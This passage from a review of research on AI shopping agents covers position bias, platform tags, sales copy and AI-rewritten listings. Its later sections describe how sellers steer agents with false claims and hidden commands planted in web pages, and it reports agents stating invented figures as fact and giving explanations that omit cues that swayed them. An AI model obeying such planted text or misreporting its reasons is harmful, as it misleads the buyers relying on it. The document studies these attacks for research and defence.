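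The hotel audit found a much smaller effect. Agents chose the hotel in the first slot about 2.9 percentage points more often than the average of the other four, an advantage worth about $12 a night. Most of that seems to come from one old model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which favoured the first slot by about 26 points and so added roughly 2 points to the average over twelve models. Most of the other models were nearly neutral.

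Better models can't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because the hotel audit included Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is older than any model in the main ACES experiments. The task probably matters too, since ACES gave the agents no user to shop for, while every request in the audit's main test described a traveller. Position may have more influence when the agent has little other basis for choosing. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) supports this reading, because its agent picked the first of two products in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of those where the other differences between the products were weak.

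Some small models hardly compare the offers. Kireyev found that Llama 3.2 1B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B picked the first option in 88% to 100% of cases, whichever hotel it was. With such an agent, a seller gains little from a better price or description, because whoever orders the list largely determines what the agent books.

Real agents also decide which listings to open before they choose. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions run with five models against field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did, and a low rank reduced their chance of opening a listing less than it did for people. They were least likely to open listings in the middle of the page. Position affected the final choice mostly for agents set to low reasoning effort, which generate less reasoning text before answering. In every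 model that put middle listings at a disadvantage, higher effort reduced that disadvantage.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found little position bias in most models when lists came in random order, and more in people, though it did not test shopping. Switching to a capable agent may therefore make a shopper's purchases depend less on the platform's ranking, unless the operator has chosen a cheap model or a low effort setting.

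### Tags, certificates and brands

The "Overall Pick" tag, which the platform awards, had a large effect on agents' choices in ACES. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it offset a price increase of 138%. The effect was even larger in the version without pictures, where the tag raised a product's share from 10% to between 56% and 73%, depending on the model.

The "Sponsored" tag slightly lowered a product's chance of being chosen, but an ad can still be worth buying because it also comes with a better position. Based on the published weights, a sponsored move from the bottom row to the top would raise a product's chance from 10% to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and about 20% with GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chance would rise to only about 11% because the tag would cancel most of the benefit.

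The effect of the environmental certificate varied even more between models, from 0.2 pp to 29.9 pp. In human studies, such certificates usually matter much less than price and ratings. The certificate appeared on the card as a single line of text, "Certified eco-friendly (Green Key)", which the agents could not check. A hotel would therefore get the same gain from displaying the line whether or not it held the certificate.

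The two hotel studies' findings on brands seem to conflict. Baig and colleagues found that belonging to a chain lowered a hotel's chance of being chosen by 1.8 percentage points. Kireyev found that 11 of the 23 models that responded to the hotels' attributes preferred all five large chains to comparable independent hotels, and 7 still did after he controlled for neighbourhood. The findings probably differ because Baig and colleagues used invented names and wrote only that the hotel belonged to a major chain, whereas Kireyev used real names, such as Hilton and Marriott, which appear in the models' training data. An independent hotel can't change what the models learned in training by editing its listing. The invented names also had a small but statistically detectable effect.

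### Details that the agent does not look up

In ACES and both hotel studies, the agent has all the information it needs from the start. A real agent often has to open another page to find a package's weight or a hotel's cancellation terms. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma tested this situation in Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where the agent has to request each piece of information separately. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports how eight models chose between coffee products in packages of different sizes.

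When the goal was vaguely worded and information was free, the agents picked the coffee with the lowest price per unit of weight in 89% of sessions. When each request for information carried a simulated cost of $10, the figure fell to 29%. The agents often had not asked for the package weight, so they could not have calculated the unit price. Clearly asking for the lowest price by weight largely solved the problem, raising the figure to 94% when information was free and 83% when it was not.

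Real shops don't charge agents $10 to read a label, so these figures can't predict how often real agents make the mistake. But opening pages takes time and computing power, and an operator may limit both. A seller with a high unit price could exploit this without lying, by putting the low total price in the title and the weight somewhere the agent is less likely to look. An honest seller can easily avoid the problem by stating the weight and unit price next to the total in the product feed.

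### The reasons agents give

Baig and colleagues also asked each model to explain its recommendation. They ranked the attributes by how often the explanations mentioned them, and again by how much each attribute changed the choices. The two rankings agreed moderately well, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The models' explanations didn't always match what influenced their choices. No model mentioned a hotel's position in more than 0.7% of its explanations, although position accounted for 4.1% of the total influence on the choices. The number of reviews also influenced the models more than their explanations suggested. One model mentioned brand in 55% of its explanations, although brand accounted for only 2% of the influence across all the models. When an agent tells its user "I chose this hotel for its rating", the rating is probably a real reason,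 but cues the agent doesn't mention may also have affected the choice.

### Which levers a seller can pull

| Who controls the lever | Levers |
|---|---|
| The seller can set it | Price, title, description, photographs, completeness of the details, line about management responses, choice of marketplace |
| The seller has to earn it | Guest or star rating, number and age of reviews, environmental certificate, reputation of the brand |
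| The platform controls it | Order of results, "Overall Pick" tag, placement and labelling of ads |

Most of the strongest influences on an agent's choice are in the second and third rows. Price is the exception, but cutting it costs the seller money on every sale. A dishonest seller may therefore fake evidence of quality, such as certificates or reviews, or rewrite the listing's text, which costs almost nothing. Allouah and colleagues found that having an AI model rewrite one product's title raised its selection share by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, without any false claims.

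A small advantage can matter a lot when the candidates are close. In repeated trials of the hotel audit, the Claude and Gemini models recommended the same hotel all five times when shown the same five cards. A hotel that narrowly loses such a comparison may therefore lose it for every user who makes the same request and sees the same candidates. A slight improvement could then win all of those bookings instead of a few more.

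### Newer models

The main ACES experiments date from August and September 2025 and used models without extended reasoning. In a later version, Allouah and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They again found that position effects differed between models, and that the "Sponsored" tag reduced a product's chances of being chosen while the platform's endorsement increased them. The models also still preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products. The hotel audit of June 2026 included Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all twelve models tested favoured higher ratings and lower prices. The direction of the main effects therefore seems reliable.

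The size of these effects is less stable. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release in 2025, the model switched from slightly favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one. One Fitbit watch's selection share fell by 25 percentage points, although neither its listing nor its rivals' had changed. A seller who tunes a listing to one model may therefore lose the gain at the next update. The exact weights in these studies may also be out of date, because the labs have since released newer models than any named here.

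### Getting into the candidate set

ACES, the hotel audit and PriceBench all give the agent a fixed set of offers, so they show how an agent chooses but not how offers reach it. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) is closer to real use. It tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on requests for products, hotels and scholarly papers. Each agent wrote its own web search, received up to ten results and could search again if none were suitable.

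Some sites already appeared in the results more than others, with Amazon supplying 12% of the shopping results and Walmart 6%. Song and colleagues tested whether the agents also preferred certain sites when choosing among them. They had another model, which could not see the site names, judge which of the user's requirements each result met. They then compared results from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

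All twelve models preferred Walmart, selecting its products 11 to 25 percentage points more often than those of an average site. Ten models preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. These preferences could outweigh how well a result met the requirements. The researchers looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. The agent selected the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a site the model preferred and the better result came from a site the model avoided. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

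Agents prefer some sites partly because of their names. When identical search results were shown under different site names, every model selected a result more often under a preferred site's name. Sellers can therefore influence agents by choosing where to publish, without changing the listing. Complete listings matter more on sites that agents avoid, because an agent may fill gaps with its assumptions about the site. Supplying the missing information reduced the preference between sites.

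Song and colleagues did not test how a seller could get its listing into the ten results. The search engine or marketplace chooses those results by rules that differ between services and that sellers can't see. The success of the fake reviews that Zendel and colleagues tested also depended heavily on that selection.

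## Sales copy, endorsements and rewritten descriptions

Once an offer is in the candidate set, its seller can still change the text that the agent compares. Much of what sellers add is ordinary marketing that need not be false, such as a sales figure, an expert's recommendation or a clearer description. The effect ranges from nothing to the equivalent of more than a fifth of the product's price, depending on the sentence and the model.

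### Putting a price on one sentence

Selection share can't separate strong cues from very strong ones. If two sentences each win every trial, both have a share of 100%, even if one would survive a much larger price difference. *A Cue's Hidden Price* solves this problem with price-equivalent auditing, a method published in October 2026. The researchers make the product with the cue more expensive until the agent stops favouring it:

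1. They pair two products that have the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications. They used six pairs of headphones and six pairs of coffee machines.
2. They add one sentence, the cue, to the description of one product.
3. They show both products to a model and ask which it would recommend. Each product carries the cue in half of the trials, and the product with the cue comes first in half of them. A liking for one product or for the first position therefore can't pass for an effect of the cue.
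4. They repeat this with the cued product priced 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26% above its rival, running 24 trials per pair at each price.
5. They find the premium at which the cued product's selection share falls to one half, by drawing a straight line between the two nearest prices.

Suppose a product costs $100, and the agent picks it in 56% of trials at $112 and in 20% at $118. The share falls by 6 percentage points per dollar, so it reaches 50% at $113, which makes the cue's price-equivalent 13%.

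One cue takes 6 × 8 × 24 = 1,152 trials, and the whole audit took 113,472 trials on seven models. GPT-4o received the full set of cues. On headphones, six of them won at least 95% of its choices at equal price. For a $100 pair, they work out as follows:

| Sentence added | Price-equivalent | Price at which GPT-4o picks it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few are left in stock | 1.6% | $101.60 |
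| The housing has a printed serial number | 2.0% | $102.00 |
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers, against a neutral sentence of similar length | 10.6% | $110.60 |
| Best-seller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | $112.90 |
| Audio experts recommend it | 19.8% | $119.80 |
| Number one best-seller with over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | $121.40 |

All six sentences would appear about equally strong in an audit at equal prices. Even the serial number won 99% of choices, presumably because almost nothing else distinguished the two products.

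Testing only at equal prices can also rank cues in the wrong order. In another test, one product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it. At equal prices, GPT-4o picked the first product in 72% of trials, less often than it picked the one with the stock notice. But the first product's share didn't fall to one half until it cost 22.3% more than the other.

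### Why a premium is not proof of irrationality

A shopper who can't try on two pairs of headphones might reasonably pay $12 more for the pair that 10,000 people chose, because sales are some evidence of quality. The audit treats every added sentence as true, so a price-equivalent combines the value of the information with the effect of its presentation. Relevance also had some effect on GPT-4o's choices. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from coffee experts was worth 21.6% of the price, compared with 1.9% for one from audio experts.

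GPT-4o's response to the wording about returns is harder to defend, because both descriptions state the same fact. The model would pay over a fifth more for a product described as kept by 9 in 10 buyers than for one described as returned by 1 in 10, although it correctly treated "25%" and "1 in 4" as equivalent.

A price-equivalent also depends on how much the model cares about price. In a simple version of the choice model, the selection share at premium g is

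S(g) = F(δ − λg)

where δ is the pull of the cue, λ is the model's sensitivity to price, and F is a rising function that equals one half at zero. The share reaches one half when δ = λg, so the price-equivalent is δ/λ. A model with a very small λ will have a large price-equivalent even for a weak cue. Amazon's Nova Micro, for example, chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more. Its price-equivalent for the claim of 10,000 customers was over 110%, which mostly reflects indifference to price.

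Claude Sonnet, by contrast, picked the product that experts recommended in 75% of trials when prices were equal, but stopped picking it when it cost 1.6% more, because the model reacts strongly to price. The table gives price-equivalents on headphones for the models that compared the products and responded to price. The researchers separately tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

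| Model | 10,000 customers | 100,000 customers | Expert recommendation | Few left in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0 or less |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

The percentages are less reliable than the ranking of the cues. Each percentage is based on six pairs of products, and rewording the request changed GPT-4o's figures for the strongest cues by up to about 8 percentage points. GPT-4o is also much less capable than current models.

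A seller can still use the method to choose what to write. For each of five pairs of headphones, the researchers measured nine possible cues, picked the strongest and tested it again, and its price-equivalent was 13.3 points higher than the average of the nine. Wording had a smaller effect than the choice of cue. Twelve truthful rewrites of one product's description that kept the same facts and cues had price-equivalents from 2.3% to 8.0%.

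### Endorsements, discounts and scarcity

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested agents in a working web shop, which gives them more information than two short product cards. Their system, ABxLab, intercepts each page and edits it before the agent reads it. The agent has two products open in separate tabs, can scroll and click, and finishes by adding one to the cart. The researchers placed one of ten short texts, which they call nudges, under a product's title. They ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models.

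Ratings usually had the largest effect. A higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of the models. A lower price added 15 to 34 points in 13 models. Price had a much larger effect when the researchers paired products with equal ratings, with Llama 4 Maverick favouring the cheaper product by 93 points.

The nudges had the largest effect when products had equal ratings and prices. For GPT-5, a nudge added 13 points on ordinary pairs, 22 points when the ratings were equal, and 53 points when both ratings and prices were equal. A seller therefore gains most from sales copy when its offer is close to its rivals' on rating and price.

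The strongest nudge was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. The second strongest was a two-for-one offer, which should sway any sensible shopper because it halves the unit price, and the third was a line calling the product a best-seller.

Thirty people also chose among the same ordinary pairs, and the nudges moved their choices by 9.9 points. Cherep and colleagues stress that agents can be far more sensitive than people. Five of the 17 models did shift by 30 points or more, but nine shifted less than people did.

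The influence of expert endorsements depended heavily on the user's stated preferences. It nearly disappeared when the researchers told the agent that the user distrusts experts. When they said that the user values experts, the agent followed the endorsement almost every time and largely ignored price and rating.

Some familiar sales techniques backfire. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) gave six models lists of ten invented coffee machines, cameras or books and asked for suggestions. They used an AI model to add one marketing technique to a product's description and paraphrase the other nine, so that the target's style didn't stand out. They compared how often the six models recommended each product over 100 runs.

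Advertised discounts and claims of popularity made coffee machines and cameras more visible with every AI model tested. Claims that few were left lowered the recommendation rate by 14 to 23 points on average, and claims that the product was for an exclusive group lowered it by 16 to 46 points. These averages count only the products with a statistically significant change, sometimes one or two out of ten, so they overstate what a typical seller would gain or lose.

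Filandrianos and colleagues also compared announcing a discount with cutting the price. In one test they halved one coffee machine's price without saying so, and in another they kept the price and advertised a discount, usually of about a quarter. The advertised discount raised the recommendation rate more than the price cut did with five of the six models, and equally with the sixth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended machines with an advertised discount 37 percentage points more often, and half-price machines only 1 point more often. The two averages cover different machines, but a seller who cuts a price would probably do well to mention it.

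Scarcity notices also did little for sellers in the other studies. They were worth at most 2% of the price in the price-equivalent audit, and Claude Sonnet chose the product with the stock notice in only 19% of trials at equal price. Allouah and colleagues found that a low-stock tag had no clear effect on two models and slightly reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chance of choosing the product. One likely reason is that low stock gives people a reason to hurry but little information about which product is better.

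These effects may be weaker in real shops. When Filandrianos and colleagues repeated part of their test on laptops and chew toys from Amazon, claims of popularity and exclusivity had effects in the same directions as before, but on fewer products. Real descriptions are longer, and many already contain sales copy, so one more claim stands out less.

Endorsements can help an unknown brand more than an established one. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested invented skincare brands against real ones such as CeraVe. When every specification was identical, three models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. When an invented brand's description also claimed expert or clinical support, the models recommended it 73% of the time. The paper estimates that this wording was worth as much as a 15.3% discount or an extra 0.17 stars. Some of the claims cited clinical trials that never happened,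 so an honest seller should expect a smaller effect.

Changing the claims of authority from moderate to aggressive raised the rate at which GPT-4o mini chose the invented brand from 69% to 93%, but lowered Claude's rate from 55% to 9%. Adding claims of popularity to the moderate version also lowered Claude's rate, to 21%. Strengthening or adding claims is therefore risky for a seller who doesn't know which agent will read the listing.

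The gain also shrinks when rivals use the same tactic. In lists of one real brand and nine invented ones, an invented brand took about 80% of recommendations when it alone made authority claims. When all nine made them, the real brand recovered to 94% and the invented brands averaged less than 1% each.

### Having an AI rewrite the listing

A seller can have an AI model rewrite a product description without knowing which phrases work. Allouah and colleagues tested this in ACES, their mock store, with one product in each of eight categories. They first ran 200 trials with the original listings. They then gave a second model a screenshot of the store, the product's features and every product's selection share, and asked it to make the description more appealing to the buying agent. They told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. Finally, they repeated the 200 trials with the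 new text.

The average gain ranged from 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4 to 5.6 with GPT-4.1, but results varied widely between products. Only six of the 24 combinations of category and model showed a significant increase, and those increases ranged from 9 to 24 points. The other products may have gained a little too, since 200 trials would often be too few to detect a change of less than about 6 points.

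Real shoppers often make more detailed requests than the ones in ACES. Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested rewritten descriptions on such requests in *E-GEO*. They collected 13,746 requests from a Reddit forum about durable products and had AI models reword them as questions to a shopping agent. A typical request is about 59 words long and mentions a budget, past experience or a planned use. They paired each request with ten relevant Amazon listings.

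For 2,000 of these requests, Bagga and colleagues picked one of the ten listings at random and had a model rewrite it without seeing the request. Five other models ranked the ten listings before and after the rewrite. The score is the average number of places the rewritten listing gained.

They first tried fifteen hand-made rules for rewriting, all carried out by GPT-4.1. Eleven did worse than simply asking GPT-4.1 to help the product rank higher, which itself had almost no effect (−0.03 places). They then used each rule as the starting point for an automatic search:

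1. The rewriting model applies the current instructions to a batch of 100 listings.
2. Four ranking models order the candidates before and after each rewrite.
3. Another model reads these results along with those of all earlier batches. It proposes new instructions meant to help with the ranking model where they did worst, without losing ground elsewhere.
4. After 20 batches, the researchers keep the instructions that scored best on a separate set of requests.

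The process needs only the ranking models' outputs, so a seller could run something similar on public models. These are the average places gained across the five ranking models for some of the rules:

| Starting rule | Hand-made version | After optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight unique advantages | +0.03 | +0.26 |
| Add questions and answers | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| Use rare vocabulary | −0.27 | +0.29 |
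| Use a confident, assertive tone | −0.64 | +0.12 |
| Write like an advertisement | −1.82 | +0.20 |
| Write a short story | −4.36 | −0.25 |

The fifteen searches produced similar instructions, which were to write factual, easy-to-scan text that matches what buyers are likely to ask and uses relevant keywords. These instructions also worked on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were not used in the searches.

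But the gains were modest. The best optimized prompt moved a listing up by less than a third of a place, and the largest improvements came from rules that had performed very badly at first. Using a better model helped more. Listings that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote from a one-sentence request rose about 0.56 places on average, so a seller with a good chatbot may not need an optimized prompt.

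### Better content or just better-sounding content

As a simple defence, E-GEO instructs its ranking models to rank manipulative descriptions lower and to list any products whose descriptions look questionable. Bagga and colleagues tried fourteen openly manipulative rewriting styles, including fake awards, invented statistics and commands to rank the product first. The more often the models flagged a style, the worse it tended to rank.

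The researchers ran the automatic search again, this time asking for text that ranked well without being flagged. Across four starting prompts, the flag rate fell by 60 points on average and the ranking improved by 2.2 places. A prompt that had begun with extreme superlatives ended up as a request for careful, factual prose. Bagga and colleagues conclude that, with this defence, higher ranks come from better content, not manipulation.

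Their results show that crude manipulation backfires with these models, and three volunteers found the rewrites from one optimized prompt largely faithful to the original listings. But a misleading description that the model doesn't detect as suspicious would also get few flags and a higher rank. Because the search rewarded avoiding flags, the rewrites' neutral tone could reflect better content or better evasion. Bagga and colleagues also acknowledge that a higher rank doesn't show that the buyer is better off. Testing that requires a measure of how well each product suits the user, which *SafeGEO* has and E-GEO lacks.

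In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, a request and two software tools that could handle it, such as weather services or email senders. One tool's description also included praise that called it world-class and popular, cited unnamed experts and promised delighted users. The praise contained no numbers or claims about what the tool could do, yet it raised the tool's selection share by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A single superlative had about the same effect as a specification that someone could check.

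Praise also led the models to choose tools that could not do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the request, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. Neither model chose a tool that did not cover the right region or language, with or without praise. The models made more mistakes when the limit and the request used different units, or when the tool fell only slightly short. A flattering description might therefore lead a weak agent to choose a bag whose laptop compartment is an inch too small.

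Wang's results are provisional, because independent raters had not finished checking that the phrases made no factual claims. The results also come from tests of two small models on short tool descriptions. In an earlier exploratory test that included larger models, all five models favoured sales copy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) also finds that labels suggesting authority, popularity or a sale make models' shopping recommendations less reliable.

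Wang's findings seem to contradict E-GEO, where writing like an advertisement lowered a listing by almost two places. Differences between the tests could explain this. Wang added praise to a description and left the facts in place, while E-GEO's rewriter replaced the whole description and may have lost useful details. E-GEO's requests were also longer, its products differed more from one another, and its ranking models had instructions to look for manipulation. Praise therefore probably helps most when the candidates are nearly equal and the description keeps its facts.

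A defensive prompt doesn't reliably remove this advantage. Filandrianos and colleagues told their models to act as unbiased recommenders and focus on product features, but claiming that a product was popular still helped it. In Wang's exploratory test, a warning that some tools came from commercial partners changed the choices of only one model in five. E-GEO's conclusion is therefore plausible for blatant manipulation but too strong for ordinary praise.

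E-GEO's optimized prompts also instructed the rewriter to keep to the facts, but a real seller may not. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) left that instruction out in *Toolflation*. They built a market of ten real tools for collecting data from Amazon and gave each tool an AI seller, which could rewrite the tool's description every round and whose only goal was to get it selected more often. Each seller saw a sample of its tool's output. The researchers had already run every tool to learn which requests it could fulfil.

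Descriptions from all five seller models came to claim more kinds of data, including some that the tools usually failed to return. Four of the models mostly added claims that their samples supported, and buying agents continued to find suitable tools. But Gemini 3.8 Flash's descriptions averaged 4.7 claims that its samples did not support. Its sellers also copied one another until their descriptions no longer distinguished the tools. The buying agents began to choose by position in the list, and the share of requests they fulfilled fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the rate expected from random choice.

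## False claims, instructions to the agent and altered photographs

In March 2024, researchers at ETH Zürich warned Microsoft and other developers that sellers could write web pages that made AI search engines favour their products. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) describes the tests behind the warning. The researchers published 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news sites on a domain they controlled, then asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to recommend something from that domain. Some pages contained a command to the AI in white text too small for a visitor to notice.

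When the pages for two comparable cameras contained no commands to the agent, Bing always recommended both. When one page contained a command, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Adding a command also raised the recommendation rate for invented cameras from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm.

A seller's advantage shrank when competitors used the same tactic. Nestaas and colleagues had four products compete and varied how many of their pages contained commands. Adding a command helped a seller whatever the others did. But when several pages had commands, the engines recommended all the products less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each seller gains by attacking but all of them end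 up worse off. Chu and Hou's invented skincare brands similarly lost their advantage once they all claimed expert support.

Commands worked better than other text on these search engines. When models chose between plug-ins (add-on tools for chatbots), wildly exaggerated claims also worked, but ordinary praise did not.

The search tests made the attack somewhat easier, because the requests told the engines to look at the researchers' own domain. Nestaas and colleagues therefore also planted a claim on their lab's GitHub page, which ordinary searches already found, that the page was the most reliable source about the lab. Both engines repeated the claim.

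### Seven basic moves

*SafeGEO*, published in June 2026, tests a much wider range of misleading text. It groups the seven moves used in the backpack listings by whether they change a page's content, the apparent support for its claims, or how the text stands out to a model. The next table shows how often a flawed product reached the agent's top three when the seller used only one move.

| Group | Move | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 |
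|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Truthful text that states the drawback | 3.4% | 8.1% | 12.7% |
| Content | Claim that the product meets a requirement, without support | 44.8% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| Content | Leave out a drawback | 68.9% | 55.3% | 80.4% |
| Content | Add praise that has little to do with the request | 42.2% | 28.8% | 71.4% |
| Support | Present the seller's page as independent or expert | 47.3% | 49.1% | 83.1% |
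| Support | Add vague references to tests, ratings or experts | 52.2% | 49.2% | 78.2% |
| Presentation | Repeat the user's terms, use emphatic headings or a question-and-answer layout | 62.5% | 72.8% | 85.6% |
| Presentation | Tell the model how to rank the product | 19.2% | 21.7% | 83.2% |

Each of the 600 requests came with about 20 candidate products and 22 source documents. The researchers chose a product that suited the user less well than the best candidate, had GPT-5.5 rewrite one document about it, and left the other 21 unchanged. They did this for three products per request. Because every promoted product was inferior to the best candidate, any rise in its rank counted as harmful promotion under the study's formal test.

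Emphatic layout was the most or second most effective tactic with all three models, and the most effective with a fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Leaving out a drawback was also among the most effective tactics. Neither requires a false statement, so a platform that only checks whether a listing's claims are true would miss both.

Instructions to the model had the least effect on Gemma and Qwen. However, every model had been prompted to ignore instructions inside source documents, so these figures measure how well commands work on an agent that has been warned. Devstral still promoted the product in 83.2% of cases.

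### Combining the moves

The seven single moves are the simplest of the study's 22 variants. Three more variants use every move in one group, and four mix the groups. The other eight are realistic documents that a seller might publish, such as a buyer's guide, a checklist or a page of frequently asked questions. These realistic documents did the most harm:

| Model | Flawed product in top three: truthful text | Average of all 22 variants | Average of 8 realistic documents | First choice breaks a firm requirement: truthful text | Average of 8 realistic documents |
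|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 56.0% | 79.6% | 16.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1% | 58.0% | 78.3% | 24.2% | 83.7% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7% | 86.3% | 90.9% | 41.1% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6% | 63.4% | 72.6% | 23.0% | 73.4% |

The study's headline figures are higher than these averages. The largest rise in top-three placement was 83.2 percentage points, from 12.7% to 95.9%, for Devstral Small 2 with a realistic document that used all seven moves. The largest rise in first choices that broke a firm requirement was 63.8 percentage points, from 24.2% to 88.0%, for Qwen3.6 27B with a comparison note that left out the drawback, added vague evidence and made the product stand out. Averaged over all 22 variants, top-three placement rose by 49.8 to 73.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

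The average rise also varied by type of product. With Gemma, it was 23.5 percentage points for carry-on backpacks and 78.7 percentage points for software that transcribes meetings.

Adding more moves did not reliably help the seller. With one of the mixed variants, which used all seven moves without imitating a real document, Gemma put the product in the top three in 29.8% of cases, less than half the rate for leaving out a drawback alone. The realistic document with the same seven moves reached 79.7%. The study suggests that a coherent document is more likely to sway agents than a collection of tricks.

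### How a flawed product reaches first place

One of the study's cases resembles the backpack example. A user wanted a carry-on bag that holds at least 35 litres and has a compartment for a 16-inch laptop. With truthful text, Gemma ranked one bag 20th because its laptop sleeve was too small or had no stated size. When a seller's note full of apparent citations replaced that text, Gemma ranked the bag first and called it a direct fit for the user's needs. Gemma cited two lines of the note as evidence, but neither confirmed that a 16-inch laptop would fit.

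In another case, Gemma correctly labelled a source as seller-controlled but still put the office chair that the source promoted in first place, even though the chair was over the user's budget.

To trace this process, the researchers compared matched pairs of Gemma's answers, one from truthful text and one from the attack. When the attack had changed the evidence Gemma's answer relied on, the answer missed the product's flaw in 54.1% of pairs, compared with 6.7% when the evidence had not changed. The product reached the top three in 92.8% of the answers that missed the flaw, and still did so in 58.6% of those that identified it. Because finding the contrary evidence is not enough, the study's most effective defence makes the agent check the evidence for each candidate before ranking.

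These attacks are a bigger problem for people who let an agent buy for them than for those who read the whole shortlist. Gemma's top three included at least one of the best products in 71.2% of cases with truthful text and 67.9% under the realistic attacks. The flawed product usually appeared alongside the good ones. But it often took first place, so an agent that bought its first choice would have broken one of the user's firm requirements in about three-quarters of cases.

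More capable agents may do better, since the three main models are fairly small and DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off. DeepSeek put the flawed product in the top three more often when the seller's misleading page was the first source it read (75.9% of cases) than when it was the last (58.4%).

### Claims against commands

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, compared claims and commands more directly, using travel recommendations. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for ranked lists of hotels, restaurants and wildlife tours in real cities, and saved the web pages that the models found. They then tried to move a real business to first place by editing a saved copy of one page:

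1. An attacking model edits the page, using one of 23 techniques.
2. The target model answers the same request again from the same pages in the same order.
3. A third model reads the answer and reports the business's position.
4. If the business is not first, the attacking model starts again from the original page, with up to 20 tries in all.

The techniques differ in where they place the text, whether they encode it so that people can't read it, and whether it makes a claim or gives a command. A claim might be an editorial verdict or a ready-made ranking that puts the business first. The business ranked first in 62 of 124 trials, compared with none of the 160 runs with unedited pages.

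To compare the techniques, Caville and colleagues measured how far the business rose:

gain = (ρ₀ − ρ*) / (L − 1)

Here ρ₀ is the starting position, ρ* is the best position in the 20 tries, and L is the number of places on the list. A business missing from a list of five counts as sixth, so reaching third place gives it a gain of (6 − 3) / 4 = 0.75. The researchers cap the gain at 1.

| Where the text goes | Claims | Commands |
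|---|---|---|
| Visible text of the page | 0.958 | 0.208 |
| Labels attached to links and images | 0.562 | 0.146 |
| The same labels, encoded | 0.500 | 0.375 |

False claims in the visible text put the business in first place in 10 of 12 trials, while commands did so in 2 of 12. Sonnet 5 sometimes recognised a command as an embedded instruction and named the page it came from. Neither model consistently recognised false claims as manipulation.

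Instructions to the agent in listings have probably become less effective since 2024 because developers have trained newer models to resist them. That training does not enable a model to detect false claims, such as a hotel's claim that it came first in a ranking.

In one of the trials, specific invented statistics worked better than general praise. The attacking model was promoting a tour operator that was missing from Sonnet 5's original list. General praise in the labels on the operator's own website earned it an honourable mention. The attacking model then invented review statistics in the same style as those Sonnet 5 had cited for rivals, and the operator rose to second place. It dropped off the list when the attacking model repeated the claim on many more links, but with fewer repetitions it reached first place on the ninth try. Sonnet 5 had written that the operator "markets itself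 as" top-rated when ranking it second, but stated the invented figure as fact when ranking it first, so a traveller could not tell that the figure came from the seller.

These results come from only eight combinations of request and model. In six, the edited page was an independent blog or guide, which an ordinary seller could not change. In the other two, the edited page was on the business's own website, and the business reached first place in 16 of 46 trials. The researchers also allowed the attacking model to lie, so an honest seller cannot learn from the comparison how much a true claim would help.

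### Agents that still obey commands

Some agents still follow commands that sellers put in their listings. For *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market in which customers' agents look for a restaurant or building contractor, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. In one set of tests, a business tried to manipulate customers' agents by including fake awards, invented customer numbers, warnings about rivals or commands in its description.

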